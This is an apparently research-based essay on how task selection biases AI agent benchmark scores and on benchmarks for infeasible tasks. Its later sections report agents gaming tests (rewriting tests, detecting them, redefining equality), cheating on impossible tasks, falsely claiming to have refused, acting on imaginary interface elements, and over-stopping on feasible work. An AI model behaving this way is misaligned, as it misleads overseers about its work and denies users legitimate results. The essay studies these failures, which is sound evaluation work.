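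The most common reason for rejection was "too easy", although agents still failed those tasks about a third of the time, a rate an employer might find alarming in routine work. Of the 349 rejected submissions that agents attempted, about 31% had a pass rate above 50% and about 42% had one of 20% or less. The review therefore removed more tasks that would have lowered the agents' scores than tasks that would have raised them.

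## How selection changes a reported score

Most builders apply several filters, some that raise the score and some that lower it. Survey statisticians have a formula for the net effect. It requires knowing, for every task in the target population, how well the agent does on it and the chance that it ends up in the benchmark, called its inclusion probability. Nobody knows both for a real benchmark, so the example here is invented.

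### A thousand invented requests

Suppose a software company gives an agent 1,000 requests in a year. Of these, 400 describe a problem clearly, and a program can test the fix. Another 250 leave out something important. Another 150 report bugs that somebody has already fixed, so the agent should change nothing. Another 100 are impossible with the tools available, and the agent should say so. The last 100, such as a request to make an error message friendlier, need a person to judge the result.

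A benchmark builder applies the usual filters to these requests. The filters keep 20% of the clear requests, 2% of the underspecified ones, and none of the rest.

| Kind of request | Requests | Agent's success rate | Inclusion probability | Expected tasks in benchmark | Expected passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear and testable | 400 | 80% | 20% | 80 | 64 |
| Underspecified | 250 | 50% | 2% | 5 | 2.5 |
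| Already fixed | 150 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infeasible | 100 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradable only by people | 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 58.5% | 8.5% | 85 | 66.5 |

The agent handles 585 of the 1,000 requests correctly, so its population score is 58.5%. On the benchmark, it passes 66.5 of 85 tasks on average, or 78.2%. The tests are fair and no answers have leaked, yet the benchmark score is 19.7 points higher than the success rate the company sees.

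### The formula

Let *Y* be the agent's result on a task (1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or its pass rate over several attempts), and let *π* be the task's inclusion probability. Adding up *π* over the whole population gives the expected number of tasks in the benchmark. Adding up *πY* gives the expected number of passes. The expected benchmark score is therefore approximately

Σ *πY* / Σ *π* = mean(*πY*) / mean(*π*)

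Subtracting the population score, mean(*Y*), gives the selection effect:

[mean(*πY*) − mean(*π*) × mean(*Y*)] / mean(*π*) = Cov(*Y*, *π*) / mean(*π*)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *Y* and *π*, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.0665 − 0.085 × 0.585, or about 0.0168. Dividing by 0.085 gives 0.197, the 19.7 points.

*Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for surveys that some people don't answer. Selection has no effect on the score if every task has the same chance of inclusion, or if the chances differ but are unrelated to how well the agent does. It raises the score if the agent does better on the tasks that are more likely to be included, and lowers it if the agent does worse on them.

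The mean of *π* is in the denominator, so a low inclusion rate allows a large bias but doesn't guarantee one. Bethlehem's formula for the largest possible bias gives 0.8 standard deviations for a survey that 60% of people answer, and 8.6 for a Dutch web survey that reached about 1.3% of adults. But if the builder in the example halved every inclusion probability, the covariance would halve too, and the expected score would still be 78.2%. SWE-bench's 2.5% yield therefore doesn't prove that its selection effect is large.

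Survey experience supports this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't respond and the bias in the results. In one of its examples, a Belgian health survey with a 61.4% response rate gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census did. In another, a quick Pew survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one with a 50% response rate showed no statistically significant difference on 77 of 84 comparisons. The slower survey was missing half its sample, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a census.

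The covariance is the quantity that matters, but nonresponse makes it hard to estimate, as Flygare and Hedlin point out in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*. A benchmark builder has the same difficulty, because calculating the covariance requires the agent's results on the tasks that the filters removed.

### When the score comes out too low

A small change to the example makes the benchmark score lower than the population score instead of higher. Suppose the 400 clear requests consist of 300 easy ones, which the agent always gets right, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. Its success rate on all 400 is still 80%. The builder drops the easy ones and keeps a fifth of the hard ones, so the benchmark has 20 hard tasks and 5 underspecified ones. The agent passes 6.5 of these 25 tasks on average, for a score of 26%, while its population score is still 58.5%.

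Leaving out work that tests can't grade may also lower a score. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of the 400 clear requests, which tests can grade, and at 95% of the 100 that need a human judge, because those are mostly short, simple edits. It would then succeed at 83% of these 500 requests but score 80% on a benchmark made only from the testable ones.

When a builder combines a filter that raises the score with one that lowers it, the two effects may partly cancel. The benchmark score can then be close to the population score by accident, and improving one filter can move it further away.

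### Narrow error bars around the wrong value

Researchers often report a benchmark score with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated random samples. For 78.2% on 85 tasks, the usual calculation gives 69.5% to 87.0%. Suppose the company had far more requests of the same kinds and the builder filtered them in the same way:

| Tasks in benchmark | Expected score | 95% interval |
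| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 78.2% | 69.5% to 87.0% |
| 850 | 78.2% | 75.5% to 81.0% |
| 8,500 | 78.2% | 77.4% to 79.1% |

All three intervals miss the population score of 58.5%, including the one from the largest benchmark, which looks the most trustworthy. The intervals account for chance in which tasks of the eligible kinds were included and in how the agent's attempts turned out, but not for the kinds of task that could not be included.

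*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify generalizing from a test score. The test data must be independent of the models and drawn independently from the distribution the claim is about, and there must be enough data. Adding tasks helps only with the last condition.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model, so the true average is known. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The estimates were too low, and larger samples did not reduce the error. The 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

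The imbalance was slight. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its being in the sample was only 0.029 in size. A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, set out in *Big data, big problems* (2021), converts this into an error:

error = correlation × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × standard deviation

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample. When *f* is 5%, the square root is about 4.4, so the error is about an eighth of a standard deviation. A random sample of about 63 responses would typically be that far off.

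Surveys of vaccination in India in 2021 show how large the error can get. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two of them with official vaccination records. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while a random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point. The smaller survey had a median of 2,700 respondents but better-controlled sampling, and its average error was 14%.

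Some benchmark statistics allow for tasks outside the test set. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The second figure has a wider interval because a different draw of questions would give a different score. But this universe includes only questions similar to those in the benchmark. In the invented example, the wider interval would still be centred on 78.2%, because a new draw through the same filters would again contain no infeasible requests.

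### Weighting the tasks that got in

If we know each task's chance of being selected, we can correct part of the error. In 1952, the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed dividing each sampled result by that chance. Clear requests had a 20% chance of entering the benchmark, so each counts as five, while each underspecified request, which had a 2% chance, counts as fifty.

The 64 passes on clear tasks then count as 320, and the 2.5 passes on underspecified tasks count as 125. Together they make 445 successes in 650 requests, or 68.5%, which is exactly the agent's success rate on these two kinds of request. Weighting has removed 9.8 of the 19.7 points. The other 10 come from the 350 requests that had no chance of inclusion. The agent succeeds at 40% of those, but weighting can't correct for their absence because no task in the benchmark represents them.

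The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, as Kawano and colleagues define it, divides by the size of the whole population. Here it would give 445 out of 1,000, or 44.5%, which counts every excluded request as a failure. The estimator is unbiased only if every task has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

Weighting also makes the result less precise. The benchmark has only five underspecified tasks, and each counts fifty times, so passing three of them instead of two in a single run raises the weighted score from 64.6% to 72.3%.

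Benchmark builders rarely know the inclusion probabilities, although they could estimate some from their own records. In SWE-bench, for example, a Flask task could count about eleven times as much as a Django task, because Flask's pull requests were that much less likely to become tasks. This weighting would correct the balance between projects, but it assumes that the Flask pull requests that became tasks resemble the ones that didn't. That is doubtful, because only pull requests with a linked issue and a test could pass the filters.

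Another idea is to have a language model predict the grade for every task, then use a smaller set of reliable grades to correct the predictions. This can make an estimate more precise when the smaller set is chosen at random. But Kawano and colleagues warn that selecting the smaller set in a biased way also biases the correction.

### Bounds for the missing tasks

The economist Charles Manski approaches missing data by asking what can be concluded from the observed data without assuming anything about the rest. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he shows that if an outcome must lie between 0 and 1, its average could fall anywhere in a range as wide as the share of data that is missing.

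In the example, the weighted results account for 445 successes among 650 requests. The agent may have failed all of the other 350, which would make its population score 44.5%. Or it may have succeeded at all of them, which would make it 79.5%. The range is 35 points wide because 35% of the requests had no chance of inclusion. (With only 85 tasks in the benchmark, each end is itself uncertain by more than ten points.)

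The unweighted benchmark score of 78.2% falls just inside this range. It would be right for the whole population only if the agent succeeded at about 96% of the excluded requests, including the impossible ones.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such bounds are called "worst case" because they use no assumptions and so are as wide as the data allow. More data of the same kind, such as another 8,000 clear tasks, would not narrow them, but a different kind of data can. If the company had people grade the 100 requests that need human judgment, it would find 50 successes. The bounds would then be 49.5% and 74.5%, which would rule out the benchmark's 78.2%.

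Assumptions can narrow the bounds too. If the agent does no better on the excluded requests than on the covered ones, its population score is at most 68.5%. Assuming it does equally well on both gives a single figure of 68.5%, which is ten points too high. Manski calls this tradeoff, in which stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". He thinks the second kind of assumption, that the missing cases are like the observed ones, is rarely credible when researchers have not controlled the selection.

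Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. His objection would apply to many agent benchmarks. If only a tenth of the target population could get into a benchmark and the agent succeeds at 80% of that tenth, its score on the whole population could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Builders would also have to guess the size of the excluded share.

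Even wide bounds can settle some decisions. A company that needs an agent to handle 80% of its requests can reject the one in the example, and a company that needs only 40% can accept it. A company that needs 60% can't tell from the benchmark whether the agent is good enough, and it is better off knowing that than relying on the 78.2%.

### Scores and rankings

Many leaderboard readers only want to know which agent is better. Task selection that stretches or shifts every score in the same way leaves the order of the agents intact, which is why Ndzomga argues that unrepresentative tasks distort rankings less than scores. But selection can also affect some agents more than others, and that can change their order.

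Two more invented agents extend the example. Agent B is slightly worse than the original, Agent A, at clear requests but more careful about checking whether there is anything to fix. Agent C is ten points worse than Agent A at everything.

| Kind of request | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear and testable | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Underspecified | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Already fixed | 40% | 70% | 30% |
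| Infeasible | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Gradable only by people | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Benchmark score | 78.2% | 74.1% | 68.2% |
| Population score | 58.5% | 67.0% | 48.5% |

Selection raises the scores of A and C by 19.7 points each, so the gap between them doesn't change. It raises B's score by only 7.1 points, so A leads B by 4.1 points on the benchmark even though B scores 8.5 points higher on the company's requests.

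Applying the bias formula to the difference between two agents gives the general condition:

A's benchmark lead = A's population lead + Cov(*Y*ₐ − *Y*ᵦ, *π*) / mean(*π*)

The order reverses if the last term has the opposite sign to A's population lead and is larger in size. For A and B, −8.5 + 12.6 = 4.1, so B moves ahead. If one agent is better on every kind of request, as A is compared with C, it stays ahead whatever the inclusion probability of each kind. If each agent is better on some kinds, the order depends on which kinds the builder admitted, and a small gap is easier to reverse than a large one.

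Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how often a change of questions reverses the order of two language models. From each of five question sets, they selected the half that least favoured some model families over others of similar ability, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same, and rescored the models on it. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 30.9% to 47.1% changed order on four of the five sets, compared with typically 11.4% to 25.2% when the half was chosen at random. On the fifth set, the selected half reversed no more pairs than a random half.

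These are question sets, and the rescoring only rearranged their existing questions. Ndzomga did use agent tasks and found that rankings held when easy and hard ones were removed, but that comparison was also limited to tasks in existing benchmarks. Neither result shows what would happen if builders added the kinds of task they had left out.

Medical AI provides some mixed evidence on whether results hold on different tasks or data. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks largely carried over to clinically meaningful ones and to a second dataset. The researchers still consider clinically meaningful tasks essential for judging whether an algorithm is ready for use.

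*Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) tested models that classify images from a swallowable camera. The models' ranking on the original dataset, Kvasir, was close to their ranking on one outside dataset, Galar, but only weakly related to their ranking on another, CV2024. Even on Galar, the second-place model had ranked eighth on Kvasir, so a hospital that tried only the top five models from Kvasir would have missed it.

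## When the right outcome is to stop or change nothing

A quarter of the requests at the last section's invented company reported bugs that were already fixed or asked for something impossible, and none of these could enter the benchmark. Researchers have recently built tests from such requests, usually by changing one thing about a solvable task. Agents that do well on ordinary benchmarks often fail these tests.

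### Why never giving up pays

An agent given an impossible request may spend hours on it, falsely report success, or damage something that was working. A benchmark in which every task has a solution cannot record these failures, because stopping is never the correct outcome. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) object that task-completion scores leave out whether an agent should have gone ahead at all.

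The scoring also favours persistence. A pass earns one point, while a failed attempt and an early stop both earn nothing, so an agent with even a 1% chance of success does best to keep going. Outside a benchmark, failed attempts have costs. If a success is worth 1 and a failed attempt costs *c*, an attempt with a chance *p* of success is worth, on average,

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Going ahead is better than stopping only when *p*, the agent's chance of success, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a failure divided by the good from a success. If the harm and the good are equal, the agent should go ahead only when it is more likely than not to succeed. If the harm is nine times as large, its chance of success must be more than 90%. Benchmark scoring usually sets *c* to zero, so a failed attempt scores no worse than stopping.

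Suppose two agents face 100 solvable requests and 25 impossible ones. One never stops, and completes 70 of the solvable requests. The other stops when it judges a request to be impossible. It correctly stops on 20 of the 25 impossible requests, but it also gives up on a few solvable ones and completes only 68. A benchmark made only from the solvable requests puts the persistent agent ahead, 70% to 68%. If stopping on an impossible request counts as correct, the persistent agent gets 56% of all 125 requests right and the cautious agent gets 70%.

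### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fix applied before the agent starts. The agent still receives the original bug report. It passes if it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it can add tests or edit comments and documentation.

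The five models tested changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases where the bug had already been fixed, even though conditions favoured them. The software was installed and ready to run, and the latest entry in the project's history was the fix. Without the history and the installation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 50% of cases instead of 65%. Adding a test that showed the bug was gone raised its rate only to 72.7%.

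The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Gloaguen and colleagues tried four versions on two of the models, and also measured how many ordinary SWE-bench Verified tasks the models solved with each version:

| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 leaves fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini leaves fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6 solves ordinary tasks | GPT-5.4 mini solves ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
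| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

A developer who chose GPT-5.4 mini's instructions by ordinary score would pick "edit the code", which led to the most needless changes. The ordinary scores differ little, mostly by less than their margins of error, so the developer could infer almost nothing from them about the large differences in the other columns.

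Asking the agent to reproduce the bug did not help unless the instructions also said that finding nothing to fix was acceptable. The records of Sonnet 4.6's runs suggest that it sometimes recognised that the bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway. With either of the two "reproduce" prompts, it recognised this in about 80% of runs, but it left the code alone in 80.5% of runs when it had explicit permission to do so and in 65.5% when it didn't. A language model classified these records, and its labels matched human ones only moderately well (80.5% precision and 75% recall), so small differences in the labelled results mean little.

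How often this matters depends on how many reports are out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports. But a duplicate may describe a bug that still exists, so this doesn't mean that half of all reports need no change. Even if only one report in ten described a bug that was already fixed, an agent that handled 1,000 reports would make between 35 and 65 needless changes.

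### Leaving broken code alone

An instruction that makes an agent more willing to stop can also make it stop too soon. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks in which the code already contained a failed fix by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, and the agent had to finish the repair.

Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. They solved 8.7% and 5.3% of the tasks, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks without the failed fix. Allowing the models to report that the bug was gone made them leave the broken code unchanged more often, in 81.3% of cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 93.6% for GPT-5.4 mini.

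Both models left half-fixed code alone more often than fully fixed code, although the two sets of tasks differ. Perhaps they saw a recent change described as dealing with the report and accepted it without checking. If so, they also made some of the correct decisions in the main test without checking.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same two errors in conversations with a critic. Depending on the model, agents edited their code after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints. Under rules telling it to stand firm, one model left code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. It worked better to have the agent write down, before replying, what it had tested. This cut edits after mistaken complaints to between 23% and 50%, and the model that had been given the rules attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports.

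When a bug does need fixing, agents show more restraint. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether the patch still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the blocks of code in an agent's patch were unnecessary by this measure, slightly fewer than in the developers' patches. By a stricter check that also compared how the program behaved, the developers' patches had fewer unnecessary blocks. The gap was under five percentage points on both checks. Agents' patches were more than twice as long as the developers', but most of the extra changes were tests and documentation. These results cover only successful fixes to bugs that existed, so they don't conflict with FixedBench. They suggest that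 agents make needless changes less because of a general habit of writing too much code than because they accept a report's claim that something is broken.

### Taking away a tool the task needs

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FeasiGen, a method for automatically making infeasible tasks. It uses tasks from four existing benchmarks, including τ-bench, that give the agent a fixed list of tools, such as one for looking up a customer and one for issuing a refund.

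Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) first attempt each task with all of its tools. If all three succeed, the method lists the tools each of them used and finds the ones on every list:

*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools used in the three successful runs, and *C* is the set of tools common to all three. The method then removes every tool in *C*. Suppose one model looked up the customer by email, another by name and the third by order number, but all three called the refund tool. Only the refund tool is in *C*, so the method removes it, which makes the refund impossible.

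This turned 2,327 original tasks into 1,036 infeasible ones. Shared use doesn't prove that a tool is indispensable, so two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. In 8 of the 15 mistakes, another tool could do the same job. For example, one task no longer had a dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine.

Cheng and colleagues told the agents to judge, before starting, whether each task was possible and to answer "STOP" if a necessary tool was missing. The false-continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which an agent went ahead. Averaged over the four sources, it ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks from τ-bench. Agents used two to five times as many tokens when they carried on until they failed as when they stopped.

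Some agents went further and produced an answer. Cheng and colleagues inspected 100 such runs and found that 91 gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorized answers to these public tasks. Their paper describes all such runs as correct completions, but its counts equal the total number of runs that continued, so it is unclear how many answers were right and how many the models made up.

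Splitting the work between a planner and an executor lowered the false-continue rate to between 2.6% and 19.6%. But Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs only on infeasible tasks, so the planners might also reject feasible ones.

FeasiGen drops any task that one of its three reference models failed, which removes more than half of the original tasks, so its infeasible tasks are variants of work that strong models already do well. The only reason for stopping that they cover is a missing tool, which other evidence suggests is relatively easy to notice.

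### Tests that no honest solution can pass

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the tests contradict the instructions to see whether agents fake success. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The correct count is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3. The agent can read and edit the tests, but its instructions are to follow the written description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, so the ideal score is zero.

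GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value in the tests had been changed, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one changed value, it passed 2.9%. Some agents rewrote the test. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. An ordinary benchmark that relied on the same tests would count all of these as successes.

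As in FixedBench, agents did better when they had an acceptable way to stop. Zhong and colleagues let the agents end a run by flagging the task for a human. This cut GPT-5's violation rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

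Anthropic has measured similar behavior in newer models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when a prompt told it not to. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time, or 3.8% with the warning. On these tasks, the warning appeared to increase Opus 4.6's cheating, from 24.0% to 31.6%.

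### An agent that does nothing

A few well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, have long had some infeasible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these two benchmarks and a third, WorkArena, to study how agents respond to goals they can't reach. They froze a run when the screen showed that the goal was out of reach, for example because a form lacked the field the user wanted filled in, and asked various models for the next action. A language model then judged whether each response reported the problem, kept searching or acted on something that wasn't there, such as by clicking an imaginary button.

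Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on something imaginary in 63% of these cases, GPT-4o in 59% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41%. These are old models, and the judge agreed with human graders only about three quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues also chose moments that tend to provoke invented actions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents do this in everyday use. A single next action also can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake a step later.

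The usual objection to infeasible tasks is that an agent can pass them by accident. Zhu and colleagues showed this with an agent that returned empty responses. It scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. The benchmark's retail tasks have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since 6% of them are impossible. In WebArena, the language model that grades the infeasible tasks marked an empty reply as correct.

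FeasiGen has a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues combine their original and infeasible tasks into one score, which counts an agent as correct if it completes a feasible task or stops on an infeasible one. The τ-bench part has 165 original tasks and 107 infeasible ones. An agent that always answered "STOP" would score 39.3% (107 of 272), while the best of the nine single agents scored 37.1%.

When a task is impossible, requiring an explanation would fail an agent that says nothing, but an agent that apologises and refuses every request would still pass. The grader also needs evidence that the agent would have done the task if it had been possible.

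### Two versions of the same task

A paired benchmark matches each infeasible task with a feasible version, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 such pairs for AgentAbstain. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, such as a name in the request, a record in the database or an available tool.

When an agent scores only if it gets both the feasible and infeasible versions of a task right, always acting or always refusing scores zero. An agent that guesses, acting with probability *q* regardless of the task, gets both versions right with probability at most *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 25%.

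None of the 17 models tested handled more than 60% of the pairs correctly. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the feasible versions and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the infeasible ones. The correlation between being able to do a task and recognising its infeasible version was slightly negative.

The models did best when a necessary tool was missing, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, at 28%. FeasiGen tests only for missing tools, so its false-continue rates may be lower than they would be for other kinds of infeasible task.

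Liu and colleagues also recorded what went wrong on the infeasible versions. In 17.8% of runs, the agent took no forbidden action but did not tell the user that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, it took a forbidden action and did not refuse. In another 2.6%, it took a forbidden action and then falsely reported that it had refused. Several models, for example, cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

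An agent can be right to stop but do so too late. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) distinguishes between agents that stop as soon as they could know a task is infeasible, agents that stop after unnecessary steps, and agents that never stop. A grader that checks only the final answer scores the first two the same, although the slower agent costs more to run and has more chances to do damage.

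AgentAbstain pairs each feasible task with an infeasible version, which is a fair test of judgment but doesn't match the mix of requests in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are nearly tied, with 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs correct. Gemini got 90.5% of the feasible versions right and 65.4% of the infeasible ones, while Opus got 76.5% and 79.0%. If one request in ten were infeasible, Gemini would handle 88.0% of requests correctly and Opus 76.8%. A user who cared far more about harmful actions than about unfinished work might still prefer Opus.

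### Results from late 2026

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 more recent models on 60 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same request and differ only in their environment. Before changing the environment, the researchers had a separate model solve the task to show it was possible. They then looked for other solutions that might still work after the change.

| Model | Stops on the infeasible version | Handles both versions correctly |
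| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% | 3.3% |

With only 60 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 13 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. But even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, mishandled three pairs in ten.

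An instruction to stop when appropriate had the same drawback as in FixedBench. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, stopped on 68.3% of the infeasible versions, up from 61.7%, but completed only 63.3% of the feasible ones, down from 68.3%. The share of pairs it got right hardly changed.

Luo and colleagues had more success when they revised the software around the model. They repeatedly found cases where the agent failed, changed the software and made new tasks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. The changes included making the agent compare conflicting sources and check its permissions before it acts. They tested the new software on 60 pairs of tasks from subject areas not used in this process. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped on 83.3% of the infeasible versions and completed 76.7% of the feasible ones, and GPT-6 Astra's paired score rose from 70.0% to 80.0%. The software roughly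 doubled the cost of running a typical model. Even so, Luna with the software matched Astra's original score and cost about 85% less than Astra without it.

Nearly all the infeasible tasks in these benchmarks began as solvable ones. The builders know a task is infeasible because they removed the tool, changed the record or contradicted the test themselves. The tasks therefore leave out requests whose feasibility is unknown, such as a report of a crash that happens once a month on one customer's computer. An agent given that report has to decide how long to search before giving up, and the builders can't determine in advance when it should stop.

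### Whether training on solvable tasks is to blame

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the tendency to act comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. They point out that most of the coding tasks used in this stage require a change. The scraping pipelines described earlier supply many such tasks, and a model trained only on them would never receive a reward for leaving code alone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian likewise blame both training rewards and benchmark scoring for what they call "compliance bias".

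This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one only on solvable tasks and the other on a mix that includes tasks where the right outcome is to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues did not train any models.

The indirect evidence is mixed. On FixedBench, giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference, but permission to leave the code unchanged made a large difference. This is consistent with the model having learned that it can only succeed by making an edit. However, the same models usually left half-fixed code alone, which a simple tendency to edit doesn't explain.

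Comparisons between models suggest that training affects how well agents recognise when to stop. They don't show which part of training is responsible, because model families differ in far more than their share of solvable training tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models were better at recognising infeasible tasks, but the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse than the next size down. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Luo and colleagues improved both task completion and stopping in GPT-5.6 Luna without retraining it, so developers can correct some of the problem outside the model.

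## Incomplete requests and work that tests cannot grade

People often leave details out of their requests to agents, and they often want qualities that a program can't check, such as code that is easy to read. Benchmark builders filter out much of this work. OpenAI, for example, used annotators to keep vague tasks out of SWE-bench Verified, and the tests for the remaining tasks check only what the code does. Researchers have since removed information from benchmark tasks to see how agents perform without it, and have asked project maintainers whether they would accept the patches that pass the tests.

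### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on more than 700 public GitHub projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and records which lines of the saved code came from the agent. They are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

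Much of what the developers asked for would not fit a benchmark that grades patches. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code. Writing new code and debugging accounted for 12.1% each. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all of the code that was saved.

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared such requests with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. From an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions, they took the first request of each session if it asked for new code or debugging, which gave them 1,589. Over half of these were text that no person had typed, such as plans written by the agent. Removing those and a few others left 718 requests.

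A language model then sorted the contents of each request by type. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and at most added something miscellaneous, such as a link. Only 7% of the 1,229 benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The last column of this table shows how agents' success changed when Kim and colleagues removed each type of information, in an experiment described below.

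| Information | Real requests that include it | Benchmark descriptions that include it | Average effect of removing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fixes: desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% | 8.0 points lower |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% | Under 1 point lower |
| Bug fixes: software versions and environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | Under 1 point higher |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | 3.4 points lower |

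The real requests were not especially short, averaging 1,427 characters compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. Kim and colleagues count a pasted error message as part of the problem statement, so a long request can still lack a description of what the program should do instead.

### The same bug with less explanation

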